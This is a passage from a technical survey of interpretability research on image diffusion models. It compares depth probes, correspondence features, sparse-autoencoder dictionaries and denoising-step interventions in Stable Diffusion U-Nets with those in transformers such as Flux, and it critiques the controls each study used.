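That is partly because the standard is higher for Flux. A smile direction in a face model only has to work on faces, and h-space hasn't passed the same tests in a large text-to-image U-Net. A fairer comparison would train a small U-Net and a small transformer on the same aligned faces and apply Haas and colleagues' principal component analysis to every layer of both. If the transformer had reusable directions for pose and age in some layer, the lack of a bottleneck wouldn't be the obstacle, and the difficulty in Flux would more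 likely come from the variety of images it can generate.

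## Probes for depth, geometry and correspondence

Researchers found directions in h-space by editing pictures and looking at what changed. Linear probes are easier than this method to repeat on a new architecture, because a depth map means the same thing for a U-Net and a transformer even if none of their layers match. But a probe shows only that depth can be decoded, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the generator uses it.

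### Depth and objects in Stable Diffusion 1

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for scene geometry in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net trained without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and labelled them with two existing networks, using TRACER to outline the most eye-catching object and MiDaS to estimate how near each pixel is. They removed explicit or distorted pictures, flat ones such as comic art, and those in which TRACER found no object. They fitted the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

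For both properties, they trained a separate linear probe on each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps and enlarged its predictions to image size. In a preliminary test, convolutional layers generally gave weaker results.

The table gives the main scores. The outline score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlined regions divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The depth score is an error, so lower is better. The trained U-Net's scores are averages over layers, while the random network's scores are its best.

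| Activations | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained U-Net | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| U-Net with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The random network has the same layers and receives the same kind of input, so its poor scores show that the probe depends on something the U-Net learned. The autoencoder's scores show that depth isn't already as easy to read from the latent as it is from the U-Net's activations.

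Chen and colleagues also found that the probes outlined the main object from the second step. MiDaS, applied to the partly denoised pictures, failed until step 11. This comparison gives the probes an advantage, because MiDaS was trained on clean photographs, while each probe was trained on activations from its own step. A fairer comparison would give MiDaS the U-Net's prediction of the clean picture at each step, which is blurred instead of noisy.

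Probes read depth more accurately from a layer shortly after the bottleneck, on the up path, than from the bottleneck itself. At the last step, the error was 0.47 for the later layer and 0.59 for the bottleneck. The bottleneck's 8 by 8 grid is half as fine in each direction, which probably explains part of the gap.

### Shifting the depth map

To test whether the U-Net uses these representations, Chen and colleagues shifted each label by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During generation, they adjusted a layer's activations $h$ by gradient descent until the frozen probe predicted the shifted label $d'$:

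$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\nabla_h\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(h),\, d'\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ is its training loss and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The researchers kept the prompt and starting noise the same. For object outlines, they changed the self-attention layers of the up path in the first five steps. For depth, they changed all the self-attention layers in the first three steps.

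They then ran TRACER and MiDaS on the finished pictures and compared the results with the shifted labels. Over about 1,850 edits of each kind, the median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures, and the median depth error was 0.63, compared with 1.02. Both networks are separate from the probe, so an edit that changed only the probe's output would not have improved these scores.

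This is good evidence that the representations affect where things appear. It is less direct evidence about distance, because shifting a whole depth map moves the objects in it without changing how far away they are. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested distance more directly by copying an object's depth values to another part of the map and making the copy more distant. A second object appeared there, and in some examples it became blurred as its distance grew. It also became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk it in the label to respect perspective, so the blur is more informative. They show only examples of this test, without scores.

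### Seven questions about pairs of regions

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used real photographs with human or sensor annotations in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*. They posed seven questions about pairs of marked regions, such as whether region A is farther away than region B. They added noise to each photograph, ran Stable Diffusion's U-Net once and averaged the activations over each region to get vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from $v_A - v_B$, or from the absolute difference if swapping the regions doesn't change the answer.

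For each question, they used 400 photographs for training and 100 to choose the timestep, layer and regularisation strength. The best layer was always D3, their name for a layer on the up path. The best timestep varied, on a scale where 1,000 is almost pure noise. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, expressed as percentages. A score is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" pair ranks above a randomly chosen "no" pair, so guessing scores 50.

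| Question | Timestep | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane? | 360 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Perpendicular planes? | 160 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Same material? | 20 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| Does B support A? | 120 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Object and its own shadow? | 160 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Parts of one partly hidden object? | 180 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Is A farther away? | 60 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

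The depth score of 99.6 is only slightly higher than that of OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP. The question is easy because the researchers kept only pairs in which one region is at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. The photographs also show indoor scenes, where things lower in the frame tend to be nearer, so a classifier could do well by using vertical position. Surkov and colleagues found that linear probes could predict position almost perfectly from the inputs to SDXL Turbo's blocks. A baseline that receives only the positions of the two regions would show how much of the score depends on position.

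The question about perpendicular planes separates the models better. Stable Diffusion leads DINOv2 by 4 points and OpenCLIP by 14, and height in the frame helps less in answering it. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a network with random weights or change any activations, so their results show only what a classifier can decode from the activations.

### Matching points without training

*Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIFT, the method Zhan and colleagues used to extract their features. DIFT needs no training. It matches a point in one picture to the position in another whose activation vector has the highest cosine similarity to that point's vector.

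The researchers tested DIFT on two U-Nets and compared each with a recognition network that learned from largely the same pictures.

| Training pictures | Diffusion U-Net | SPair-71k score (%) | Comparison network | SPair-71k score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.5 | OpenCLIP | 41.4 |
| ImageNet, no labels | Ablated Diffusion Model | 52.0 | DINO | 36.7 |

These scores count all points equally. Averaging over the 18 object categories instead gives 57.7 for Stable Diffusion, the figure Gan and colleagues compared with Flux. The diffusion models lead by 15 points or more in both pairs, so training data isn't the main reason for the lead. Tang and colleagues suggest that denoising requires informative features at every pixel, while OpenCLIP and DINO learn from comparisons of whole images.

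DIFT involves no training, so it can't overfit, but it also can't learn to ignore unhelpful channels. This makes it sensitive to channel scale, so Flux needed channel rescaling before the same test gave a sensible score.

### Choosing a layer and a noise level

DIFT's method has become the usual way to extract a diffusion model's features from a photograph. The researcher adds noise to the photograph, because the network never learned to process clean pictures, then runs the network once and records the activations of one layer. Averaging over several noise samples helps a little, raising the matching score from 57.9 to 59.5 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. *CleanDIFT* (2024) later proposed a way to extract features without adding noise.

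Researchers still have to choose which layer and noise level to take features from. Tang and colleagues tried combinations of the two for each task. More noise and earlier layers tended to give features that reflect what an object is, while less noise and later layers gave finer detail.

A layer chosen this way on a U-Net has no counterpart in a transformer. Zhan and colleagues number the stages after the bottleneck from the output inwards, so D3 is the second of them. It works on a coarse grid and receives detail from the down path through a skip connection. The third block of Flux has only the number in common with it. Matching by relative depth would pair D3, the sixth of the U-Net's eight stages, with about the 43rd of Flux's 57 blocks, but nothing in Flux's design suggests that the two are similar.

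Even studies of the same U-Net design number its layers differently. Chen and colleagues count the up path from the bottleneck outwards, so their Decoder 2 appears to be the stage that Zhan and colleagues call D3. Both studies obtained good results at that stage.

Timesteps need converting too. What the network receives depends on the ratio of picture to noise, usually expressed as the signal-to-noise ratio $\text{SNR} = \alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$. Suppose a noise-predicting model mixes the two with weights $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$. Flux's weights are $1-t$ and $t$, so the matching time satisfies

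$$\frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{0.8}{0.6}, \qquad t = \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43 .$$

The same timestep number could give one model a much noisier picture than the other, and a difference in probe scores might then come from the input.

### How the prediction target changes the layers

When researchers test every layer of a diffusion model on matching points between images, the score usually rises with depth and then falls. The common explanation is that the features go from coarse to fine, and the score peaks where their level of detail suits the task. This explanation is plausible for a U-Net, whose grid size changes, but less so for a transformer. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* that how the score changes with depth depends largely on what the model has to predict.

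They trained versions of one transformer on ImageNet for 200,000 steps each. The versions differed only in the prediction target, the weight given to different noise levels during training, and the path along which picture and noise are mixed. The targets were the noise $\epsilon$, the clean latent $x_0$, the difference $u = \epsilon - x_0$ that Flux also predicts, and a family in between:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\,\epsilon - \sin\theta\,x_0 .$$

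At 0° this is pure noise, at 45° it is proportional to the difference, and at 90° it is the clean latent with its sign reversed. The researchers converted every loss to the same scale, so that changing the target didn't also change how much each noise level counted. They compared the models at matched signal-to-noise ratios. Most matching tests used very light noise, equivalent to $t \approx 0.05$ in Flux.

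Meng and colleagues divide the layers into three phases. In the preparation phase, the network extracts the noise and the clean latent from its input and stores them in separate parts of the residual stream. In the rising phase, it forms an abstract representation of the picture, which matching relies on. In the descent phase, it combines this representation with the stored signals to encode the prediction target.

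To test what the early layers contribute, they set some outputs to zero in a model trained on the 45° target.

| Outputs set to zero | Prediction loss | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3852 | Baseline |
| Attention, preparation phase | 0.3863 | – |
| MLPs, preparation phase | 0.4176 | Improves |
| The same number of layers, rising phase | 0.4255 | Falls |

Removing the early MLPs makes the model about 8% worse at predicting its target but better at matching points. Meng and colleagues explain that the stored signals, which later layers need, disturb the cosine similarities. A researcher who saw only the matching scores might have concluded that the early MLPs were useless.

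This is good evidence that the early MLPs do something the matching score doesn't capture, but it doesn't establish that the descent phase uses their output. The rising phase might also use it to build something that matters for prediction but not for matching.

Linear regressions on the activations provide evidence for the rising phase. The clean latent becomes steadily easier to predict in deeper layers. DINOv2 features, a proxy for a more abstract description of the picture, are easiest to predict at roughly the layer where matching peaks.

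To study why matching scores fall after their peak, Meng and colleagues added one trainable linear layer to the matching test. Scores improved throughout the network, but most after the peak, and whitening the activations had a similar effect. The late layers therefore still contain much of the semantic information, in a form that cosine similarity captures poorly. The best layer for a trained probe may then differ from the best layer for DIFT, even in the same model. Meng and colleagues accept that a shift from coarse to fine features may also contribute to the fall.

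#### Targets that mix noise and picture

The preparation phase lasted longer the closer the target was to an even mixture of noise and picture. Meng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a mixed target requires the network to prepare both signals, whereas a pure target mainly requires one. The other is that what the network needs to prepare depends on how noisy the input is. In a very noisy input, the noise is easy to read and only the picture has to be recovered, while in a nearly clean input the reverse is true. A pure target is too easy at one end of the noise range to train the network properly there, so the network learns to prepare only one signal.

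To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers replaced either the noise part or the picture part of the early MLP outputs with random values. The table gives the average prediction loss over three seeds. Losses can be compared only within a row.

| Model and input | Unchanged | Picture part replaced | Noise part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the picture, cleaner input | 0.073 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
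| Predicts the picture, noisier input | 0.335 | 0.838 | 0.771 |
| Predicts the noise, cleaner input | 0.396 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| Predicts the noise, noisier input | 0.063 | 0.230 | 0.238 |

Two explanations each fit three of the four rows. If the target determines which signal matters, replacing that signal should do more damage in both of each model's rows, but this fails in the first row. If the input determines it, the noise part should matter more for cleaner inputs and the picture part for noisier ones, but this fails in the last row. Meng and colleagues suggest that both explanations may be partly right. Most of the differences are small.

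Some combinations of target and weighting flattened the matching curve altogether. This happened to the noise-predicting model when training emphasised very noisy inputs. Such inputs are almost identical to the noise the model has to predict, so it can get a low loss without learning much about pictures. The picture-predicting model's curve was also flat under a balanced weighting, the version used in the replacement test above.

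A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean bad pictures, and a low matching score is a poor guide to how well a model generates. Of the six models compared on generation, the picture-predicting model with balanced weighting had the best FID, at 60.6, and the noise-predicting model with the flat curve had the worst, at 82.7.

#### What this means for comparing a U-Net with Flux

The results of Meng and colleagues suggest that the different prediction targets of Stable Diffusion 1 and Flux could alone change which layers semantic features appear in and how easy those features are to read. So if a probe works best at different relative depths in the two models, the U-Net's shape may not be the reason. This is an inference, since the study includes neither a U-Net nor Flux. Comparing a noise-predicting U-Net with a difference-predicting U-Net trained on the same data would test it.

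The researchers tested another prediction of their account using REPA, a training method that aligns one hidden layer with DINOv2 features. They expected REPA to work best when the aligned layer was near the end of the preparation phase. Because that phase shortens during training, they moved the aligned layer from 13 down to 9 during the first 50,000 steps. This gave an FID of 11.4, compared with 12.3 for the reverse schedule, which supports the account for at least one alignment target.

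Because the preparation phase shortens with training and Flux was trained for much longer, its preparation phase might be shorter than a comparison with these models suggests. Meng and colleagues warn of a gap between their models and larger ones such as Flux and Qwen-Image. They can't explain why noise and picture targets behave so differently under the same weighting, and rescaling the latents to match the noise didn't remove the difference. Most of their evidence concerns matching, so depth might follow a different curve.

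### Geometry in diffusion transformers

Researchers can also read depth from frozen image transformers, as Gan and colleagues did when they tested the massive channels, but the most detailed geometry probes come from video generators. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict depth, 3D points and camera positions from features of four video frames. As in DIFT, they added noise and ran the generator once. The table gives depth errors on videos of single objects (CO3Dv2) and of large, cluttered scenes (DL3DV).

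| Features | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.151 | 0.323 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.196 | 0.445 |
| CogVideoX | 0.231 | 0.608 |
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.209 | 0.534 |
| Fast3R, trained to predict 3D points | 0.145 | 0.514 |

WAN2.1 comes close to Fast3R on objects and clearly beats it on scenes. Fast3R was trained on the object dataset but not the scenes, which may explain why it leads only on objects. CogVideoX does worse than DINOv2 on both, so not all video transformers provide good depth features. Larger models don't always do better either. On 3D points, the larger WAN model had 23% less error than the smaller one, while the larger CogVideoX had 2% more.

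These probes have four attention layers and additional prediction networks, so they are far more powerful than a linear probe. As a control, Huang and colleagues train the same probe on DINOv2 features. The errors are much lower with WAN2.1's features, so the probe alone can't explain WAN2.1's results. Chen and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion represents depth linearly, but these results don't show the same for the transformers. The reference depths also come from another network, VGGT, whose design the probe resembles.

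In every video generator Huang and colleagues tested, the best features came from a middle layer with fairly light noise, but not the lightest. This fits the rise and fall that Meng and colleagues describe, although the tests covered only three layers and four noise levels. Huang and colleagues didn't include a U-Net, and their depth errors use a different scale from those of Chen and colleagues, so we can't use these results to rank the two architectures.

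*Geometry Forcing* (2025) describes a similar test that uses a multi-layer depth predictor on a frozen video diffusion model. It then trains the diffusion model to make its features more geometric.

Some comparisons of depth quality use retrained generators, so they don't isolate what the original generators represented. *JointDiT* (2025) uses a model based on Flux to generate images and depth maps together, and its 3D reconstructions look more accurate than those of two systems based on Stable Diffusion. Its developers assume that the image model and the architecture explain the difference, but they don't separate the two effects. *EagleDepth* (2026) adapts a distilled FLUX.2 model to estimate depth by adding trainable low-rank matrices to its transformer blocks. For a single 3,072 by 3,072 weight matrix, an adapter of the rank used in EagleDepth has about 1.6 million parameters, while a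 linear depth probe on the same model would have about 3,000. Good depth maps from such a system show that Flux is a useful starting point for training, but not that the original generator already represented depth.

### What different controls rule out

A probe's score is meaningful only when compared with what the probe could achieve without the learned features. In *Geometry Without Coordinates*, Doğan, Leuze and Schöttl (2026) retrained the Stable Diffusion 1.5 U-Net to turn laser scans of streets into depth maps and segmentations, then trained linear probes to recognise the class of each scanned point, such as car or road. As a control, they replaced the activations with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and spread in every channel.

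The best probe scored 0.23 on the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match, and about 0.035 on the noise, so it wasn't just exploiting class frequencies or the typical size of each channel. But matched noise is an easy control to beat, since it contains no information about the scene. A probe on the raw input would beat it too if the input had any connection with the classes. The U-Net receives the distance and reflected brightness of each point, both of which could help to tell a car from a road. The probe may therefore be picking up information that was already in the input, especially since the best scores on the down path came from the layers nearest the input. Running a probe on the raw laser data would test this.

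The random-weights control of Chen and colleagues is stricter, because a random network still passes on information about its input. Their autoencoder control tests what a probe can recover from the latent alone. Comparing a U-Net with Flux would need both controls for each model. Otherwise a difference in scores could come from the autoencoder, since Flux's latent has four times as many channels as Stable Diffusion's.

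When Doğan and colleagues joined the activations from all levels of the U-Net into one vector, the probe did worse than on the best single level, even though the joined vector included that level's activations. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting a wider input with the same training. Flux's 3,072 channels could therefore help or hurt a probe, depending on how much data it has. Reducing both models' activations to the same width and tuning the regularisation separately for each would make a comparison fairer.

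### Testing whether a transformer uses depth

Chen and colleagues found evidence that a generator uses depth by shifting the depth map, but their generator was a U-Net. The geometry probes on transformers described here show only that depth can be decoded. The MLP experiment by Meng and colleagues is a reason not to infer that a transformer uses whatever a probe can decode, because a change that improved the probe's score made the transformer worse at its own task.

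Repeating the intervention on Flux would take more than fitting a new probe. Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026), in *When Geometry Aligns*, studied what happens when someone mirrors activations inside a network. In a U-Net, mirroring only one of the two feature maps that meet at a skip connection gives the next layer two conflicting layouts. In a transformer, the conflict can arise between attention heads. If $\Pi$ mirrors the positions and $O_1,\dots,O_H$ are the outputs of the heads, then mirroring all of them gives

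$$\big[\Pi O_1,\dots,\Pi O_H\big]\,W^O = \Pi\,\big[O_1,\dots,O_H\big]\,W^O ,$$

which is a mirrored version of the normal output. Mirroring only one head generally mixes the two layouts.

Faramarzi and colleagues report that consistent changes kept the activations more stable than inconsistent ones. Their main experiment fine-tuned the Stable Diffusion 2.1 U-Net on 500 pet photographs, with smaller supporting tests on transformers. Even a consistent change to the attention output leaves a conflict, however, because the transformer adds that output to a residual stream $x$ that still has the old layout:

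$$x + \Pi Y \neq \Pi(x + Y).$$

Here $Y$ is the combined output of the heads. A depth edit in Flux might therefore work better on the residual stream than on the attention outputs that Chen and colleagues changed.

Flux's text tokens also complicate depth edits because, unlike Stable Diffusion's fixed prompt vectors, they take in information from the picture. They could carry the old layout past the edit and partly restore it. If a depth edit failed in Flux, a researcher would have to repeat it with the text tokens held at values from a picture with the new layout before concluding that Flux doesn't use depth.

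## Denoising steps, and what one-step generation leaves untested

Chen and colleagues shifted the depth map in Stable Diffusion only during the first three of 15 denoising steps. Their result shows that the U-Net uses depth at that stage, but the same edit might do nothing at step 12. A many-step model runs the whole network again at every step, each time on a cleaner input, so a feature can be active at one step, readable by a probe at another, and able to change the picture only at a third. A test therefore validates a feature only for the steps at which researchers ran it.

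Most dictionaries for SDXL Turbo and Flux Schnell come from one-step generation, where timing isn't an issue. This makes the features easier to study, but it also means some findings about many-step models have no one-step counterpart.

### Layout and style in Stable Diffusion

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 denoising steps. They studied the bottleneck and the nearest transformer block on either side of it. Like Surkov and colleagues, they trained the SAEs on each block's update and used dictionaries of 5,120 features.

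They named features with image-recognition models instead of a language model. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts, outlined the objects in them, and gave a feature an object's name if its active region matched the object's outline, using an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. They then averaged the word vectors of each feature's names.

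These word vectors can be used to predict where an object will appear. At each position, the method compares the vectors of the most active features with the vector for a noun in the prompt, and marks the position if they are similar. On 5,000 new prompts, the regions predicted from the bottleneck at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. At that step, the model's own estimate of the clean picture shows nothing recognisable. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle step.

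An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Captions tend to name large objects near the centre, so a mask that always covers the middle of the picture might also do fairly well. A stricter control would swap the predictions between two pictures with the same prompt but different starting noise. If the score fell, the features would have to contain information about each picture's own layout.

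Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the picture. For layout, they tried to confine an object to one quadrant $S$ by changing the bottleneck's update:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_{c} f_c & \text{inside } S\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c} f_c & \text{outside } S,\end{cases}$$

where the $f_c$ are the features with that object's name and $\beta$ sets the strength. For style, they added a single feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. A style edit counted as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's names by any amount.

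| Stage of the edit | Object in chosen quadrant (chance: 25%) | Style edits that succeed | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits in the early stage can move objects, but style edits there change the picture a lot without producing the intended style. Style edits work in the middle stage and mostly leave objects where they are. Edits in the final stage change little except texture.

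The layout edits weren't equally strong, however. Their nominal strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one. Weaker edits may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the middle-stage edits already distorted pictures without moving the objects. In one example, an edit meant to move a large book turned a teacup in the chosen quadrant into a second book.

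The finding about early style edits is less secure. Each stage has its own dictionary, so the researchers found counterparts of the middle-stage style features by comparing word vectors. Those vectors come from the names of objects, which don't include styles such as a cartoon look. The early edits may therefore have failed partly because the method picked unsuitable features.

### A dictionary that receives the timestep

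Training a separate dictionary for each denoising step makes it hard to follow a feature across steps. One alternative is to pool activations from all steps. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), SAeUron does this for a single block, without giving the dictionary the timestep as an input. SharedSAE extends the idea to several U-Net blocks at once.

For diffusion transformers, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, proposed a shared dictionary that does receive the timestep. Their study, which later appeared at the AAAI 2026 conference, trained one such dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α. Before encoding an activation $x$, TIDE rescales it:

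$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t).$$

The scale and shift start from the values in the model's own adaptive layer normalisation and then change during training. They let the dictionary correct for channels whose level or spread depends on the timestep, as the massive channels' level does. An ordinary SAE might need extra features to make the same correction.

The table compares TIDE with ordinary SAEs on pictures that weren't used to train them. Half of the dictionaries were trained on only a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens.

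| Dictionary | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| Ordinary SAE, sampled tokens | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE, sampled tokens | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Using the timestep reduces the error by 17% to 19%, but sampling tokens improves cosine similarity more. All four dictionaries are much less sparse than those for SDXL Turbo. Each has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%, so about 3,700 features would be active per token, compared with at most 160 for SDXL Turbo. Having so many active features makes good reconstruction easier, but it would also give a person far more features to interpret.

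The timestep makes a bigger difference in Flux Schnell, where Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Without the timestep, the transcoders for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. So activations can differ considerably from step to step even in a four-step model.

Huang and colleagues also tracked TIDE's features during generation. Their similarity changed abruptly around the step at which contours appeared, which the team takes as support for coarse-to-fine generation. The training loss penalizes differences between neighbouring steps, which may have smoothed the rest of the curve but is unlikely to have created the abrupt change. The team also edited features to remove Rococo ornament from a building or make a boy look older. But they didn't make the same edit early, midway and late,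 so TIDE provides no transformer counterpart to the intervention results for Stable Diffusion.

### Whether the order carries over to transformers

Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers to behave similarly, because they think the concepts a model learns depend mostly on the denoising objective. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They start with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and keep the new prompt until the end. A vision-language model then checks whether the person looks old. Repeating this for every step and many starting noises shows how late the concept can still be added to the image.

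The tests covered about 800 combinations of concept and context on two U-Nets (Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL) and three transformers (PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux Dev). Concepts had to be introduced in a similar order in all five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be introduced early in denoising, and age and gender by the middle, while accessories could be introduced later. Context also mattered. In SDXL, a horse in a living room had to be introduced earlier than a cat in the same setting.

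Concepts generally had to enter earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux Dev than in the other models. Both are transformers trained with rectified flow, which teaches a model to follow straight paths between noise and picture. PixArt-α is also a transformer, but it learned by conventional diffusion, and Sammani and colleagues group it with the U-Nets. The training method therefore explains the timing better than the architecture does, although the comparison includes no rectified-flow U-Net. The models may also reach different noise levels after the same share of their steps, so some of the difference could come from the noise schedule.

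Layout also settles early in newer transformers. *CAST* (2026) measured how well the predicted clean picture matched the prompt at each step. The match improved steeply, then levelled off at about 11% of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then, the predicted pictures already showed the main layout.

Differences in method may explain why Sammani and colleagues find that style has to enter early, while Tinaz and colleagues could control it only in the middle stage. A switched prompt stays in place until the end, whereas an edit confined to the early stage stops while most of the denoising is still to come, so the original prompt can turn the picture back towards a photograph. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026), a study of concept removal, supports this explanation, reporting that content is settled early while style needs "continuous enforcement"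 across the steps. The first two studies also define success differently. A slight cartoon texture may be enough to raise CLIP similarity but not enough for a vision-language model to classify the picture as a cartoon.

In experiments that change the prompt, the broad order of events during denoising seems to carry over from U-Nets to transformers. Researchers don't yet know whether individual sparse features affect the image at the same steps in both.

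### What a single step removes

Suppose a sampler takes $N$ steps, $z_{i+1} = F_i(z_i)$, and an edit during step $i$ changes that step's result by a small amount $u_i$. The change in the final latent is then approximately

$$\delta z_N \approx J_{N-1}\cdots J_{i+1}\,u_i ,$$

where each $J$ is the matrix of one later step's sensitivities to its input. If 20 later steps each shrink the change by 10%, only 12% of it remains. If each enlarges it by 10%, it ends up 6.7 times as large. In one-step generation there are no such matrices, and the final change is simply $u_i$.

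A one-step test therefore can't show whether a many-step model would keep, repair or amplify an edit. Models sometimes drop things they have started to draw. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) prompted SDXL for a dog and a cat on a sofa. Partway through, the predicted picture contained a cat's face, but the finished picture showed only a dog. A feature for cats might have been active and even causally effective midway without leaving a trace in the result.

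A one-step model also gives researchers no choice of when to intervene. In Flux, Shabalin and colleagues could avoid artefacts by ending their edits after five of seven steps. With only one step, a researcher can still choose the block, region and strength of an edit, but can't retry a failed edit at a different step.

In one-step generation, the network receives only pure noise, never the partly formed picture it would receive in later steps of a longer process. Features that sharpen an existing edge or correct a badly drawn hand may therefore never become active, and if they don't, a dictionary trained on one-step activations can't contain them.

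On the other hand, causes are easier to trace in one-step generation. For each position and layer, one-step SDXL Turbo produces one activation, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces 100 over 50 guided steps. A change to Flux's first block at the first step passes through 56 more blocks in a one-step run and more than 1,400 in a 25-step run. If an edit adds a hat in a one-step run, the researcher doesn't have to work out which later step drew it.

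### From one step to four in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo can generate a picture in one step or four with the same weights, so features found in one-step generation can be checked in a longer process. Surkov and colleagues generated 100 pictures in four steps and applied their one-step dictionaries to every step without retraining. Explained variance stayed high throughout. This tests generalisation because three of the four steps start from a partly denoised picture, and the dictionaries' training data included no such pictures. A comparison with dictionaries trained on the later steps would show how much the one-step dictionaries miss.

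They also measured how much the active features overlap between neighbouring steps, using the cosine similarity between the two steps' sets of 5,120 coefficients. The overlap rose quickly and then stayed high for most of the process, in both SDXL Turbo and the longer SDXL process.

High overlap between neighbouring steps still allows large changes over a whole run. If the similarity were 0.95 at every comparison (an invented figure), the vector of coefficients could turn by about 18° each time. After five such turns in the same direction, the similarity between the first and last vectors would be close to zero. This matters more for SDXL than for SDXL Turbo, whose four steps allow only three comparisons.

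Overlap also leaves out what the rest of the network does with a feature. If feature $\rho$ has the direction $f_\rho$ and the coefficient $s^{(t)}_\rho$ at step $t$, it changes the final picture by approximately

$$s^{(t)}_\rho\, G_t f_\rho ,$$

where $G_t$ is the sensitivity of the final picture to the block's output at that step. The overlap score compares the coefficients $s$ but not the sensitivities $G_t$. A layout feature can have the same coefficient at the first and last steps and move an object only at the first.

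Surkov and colleagues found signs of this when they added features during different parts of a 25-step SDXL run. Edits that started later preserved more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1, the block associated with style, began to work later than features from down.2.1, the block associated with composition. These results come from example pictures that were not scored. Their benchmark, RIEBench, can't test this because it averages each feature's coefficient over the steps before choosing which features to move. A simple experiment on SDXL Turbo would be to add the same feature at the same strength in four separate runs, each time during a different one of the four steps, and compare the results.

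#### Content carried over from earlier steps

Some of the overlap may exist only because activations carry content forward from one denoising step to the next. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) recorded bottleneck activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, ten steps apart, in a 50-step run. A linear prediction from one point to the next explained about 67% of the variance. A feature that represents a dog can thus stay active long after the steps that determine that the image will contain one.

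Their method, ReSAE, subtracts the linear prediction and trains a dictionary on the remainder, so that features represent what is new at each point. To test it, they switched the prompt at one of four known times and trained a classifier to identify the time from the resulting change in the features. The classifier was 45% accurate with ReSAE's features and 31% accurate with features from a dictionary trained on the same sequences without the subtraction. Guessing would be 25% accurate.

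Earlier switches also change the picture more, so the size of the change partly indicates when the switch happened. When Yeung and colleagues removed that clue, accuracy rose to 54% for ReSAE and fell to 27% for the other dictionary. The ordinary features showed that something had changed, but knowing which features changed barely helped identify when the switch happened.

Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a class-conditional transformer, by switching the class label at one of three times. Using the five most informative features, a classifier identified the time of the switch in 62% of cases with ReSAE and 54% with a TIDE-style dictionary, compared with 33% for guessing. After they removed the size of the change, the two dictionaries did equally well with five features, but ReSAE still did better when the classifier could use all the features. Giving a dictionary the timestep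 therefore doesn't guarantee that its features record when content enters the picture. ReSAE's features do this better, but Yeung and colleagues leave open what the features mean and what they cause.

### When the structure of the picture settles

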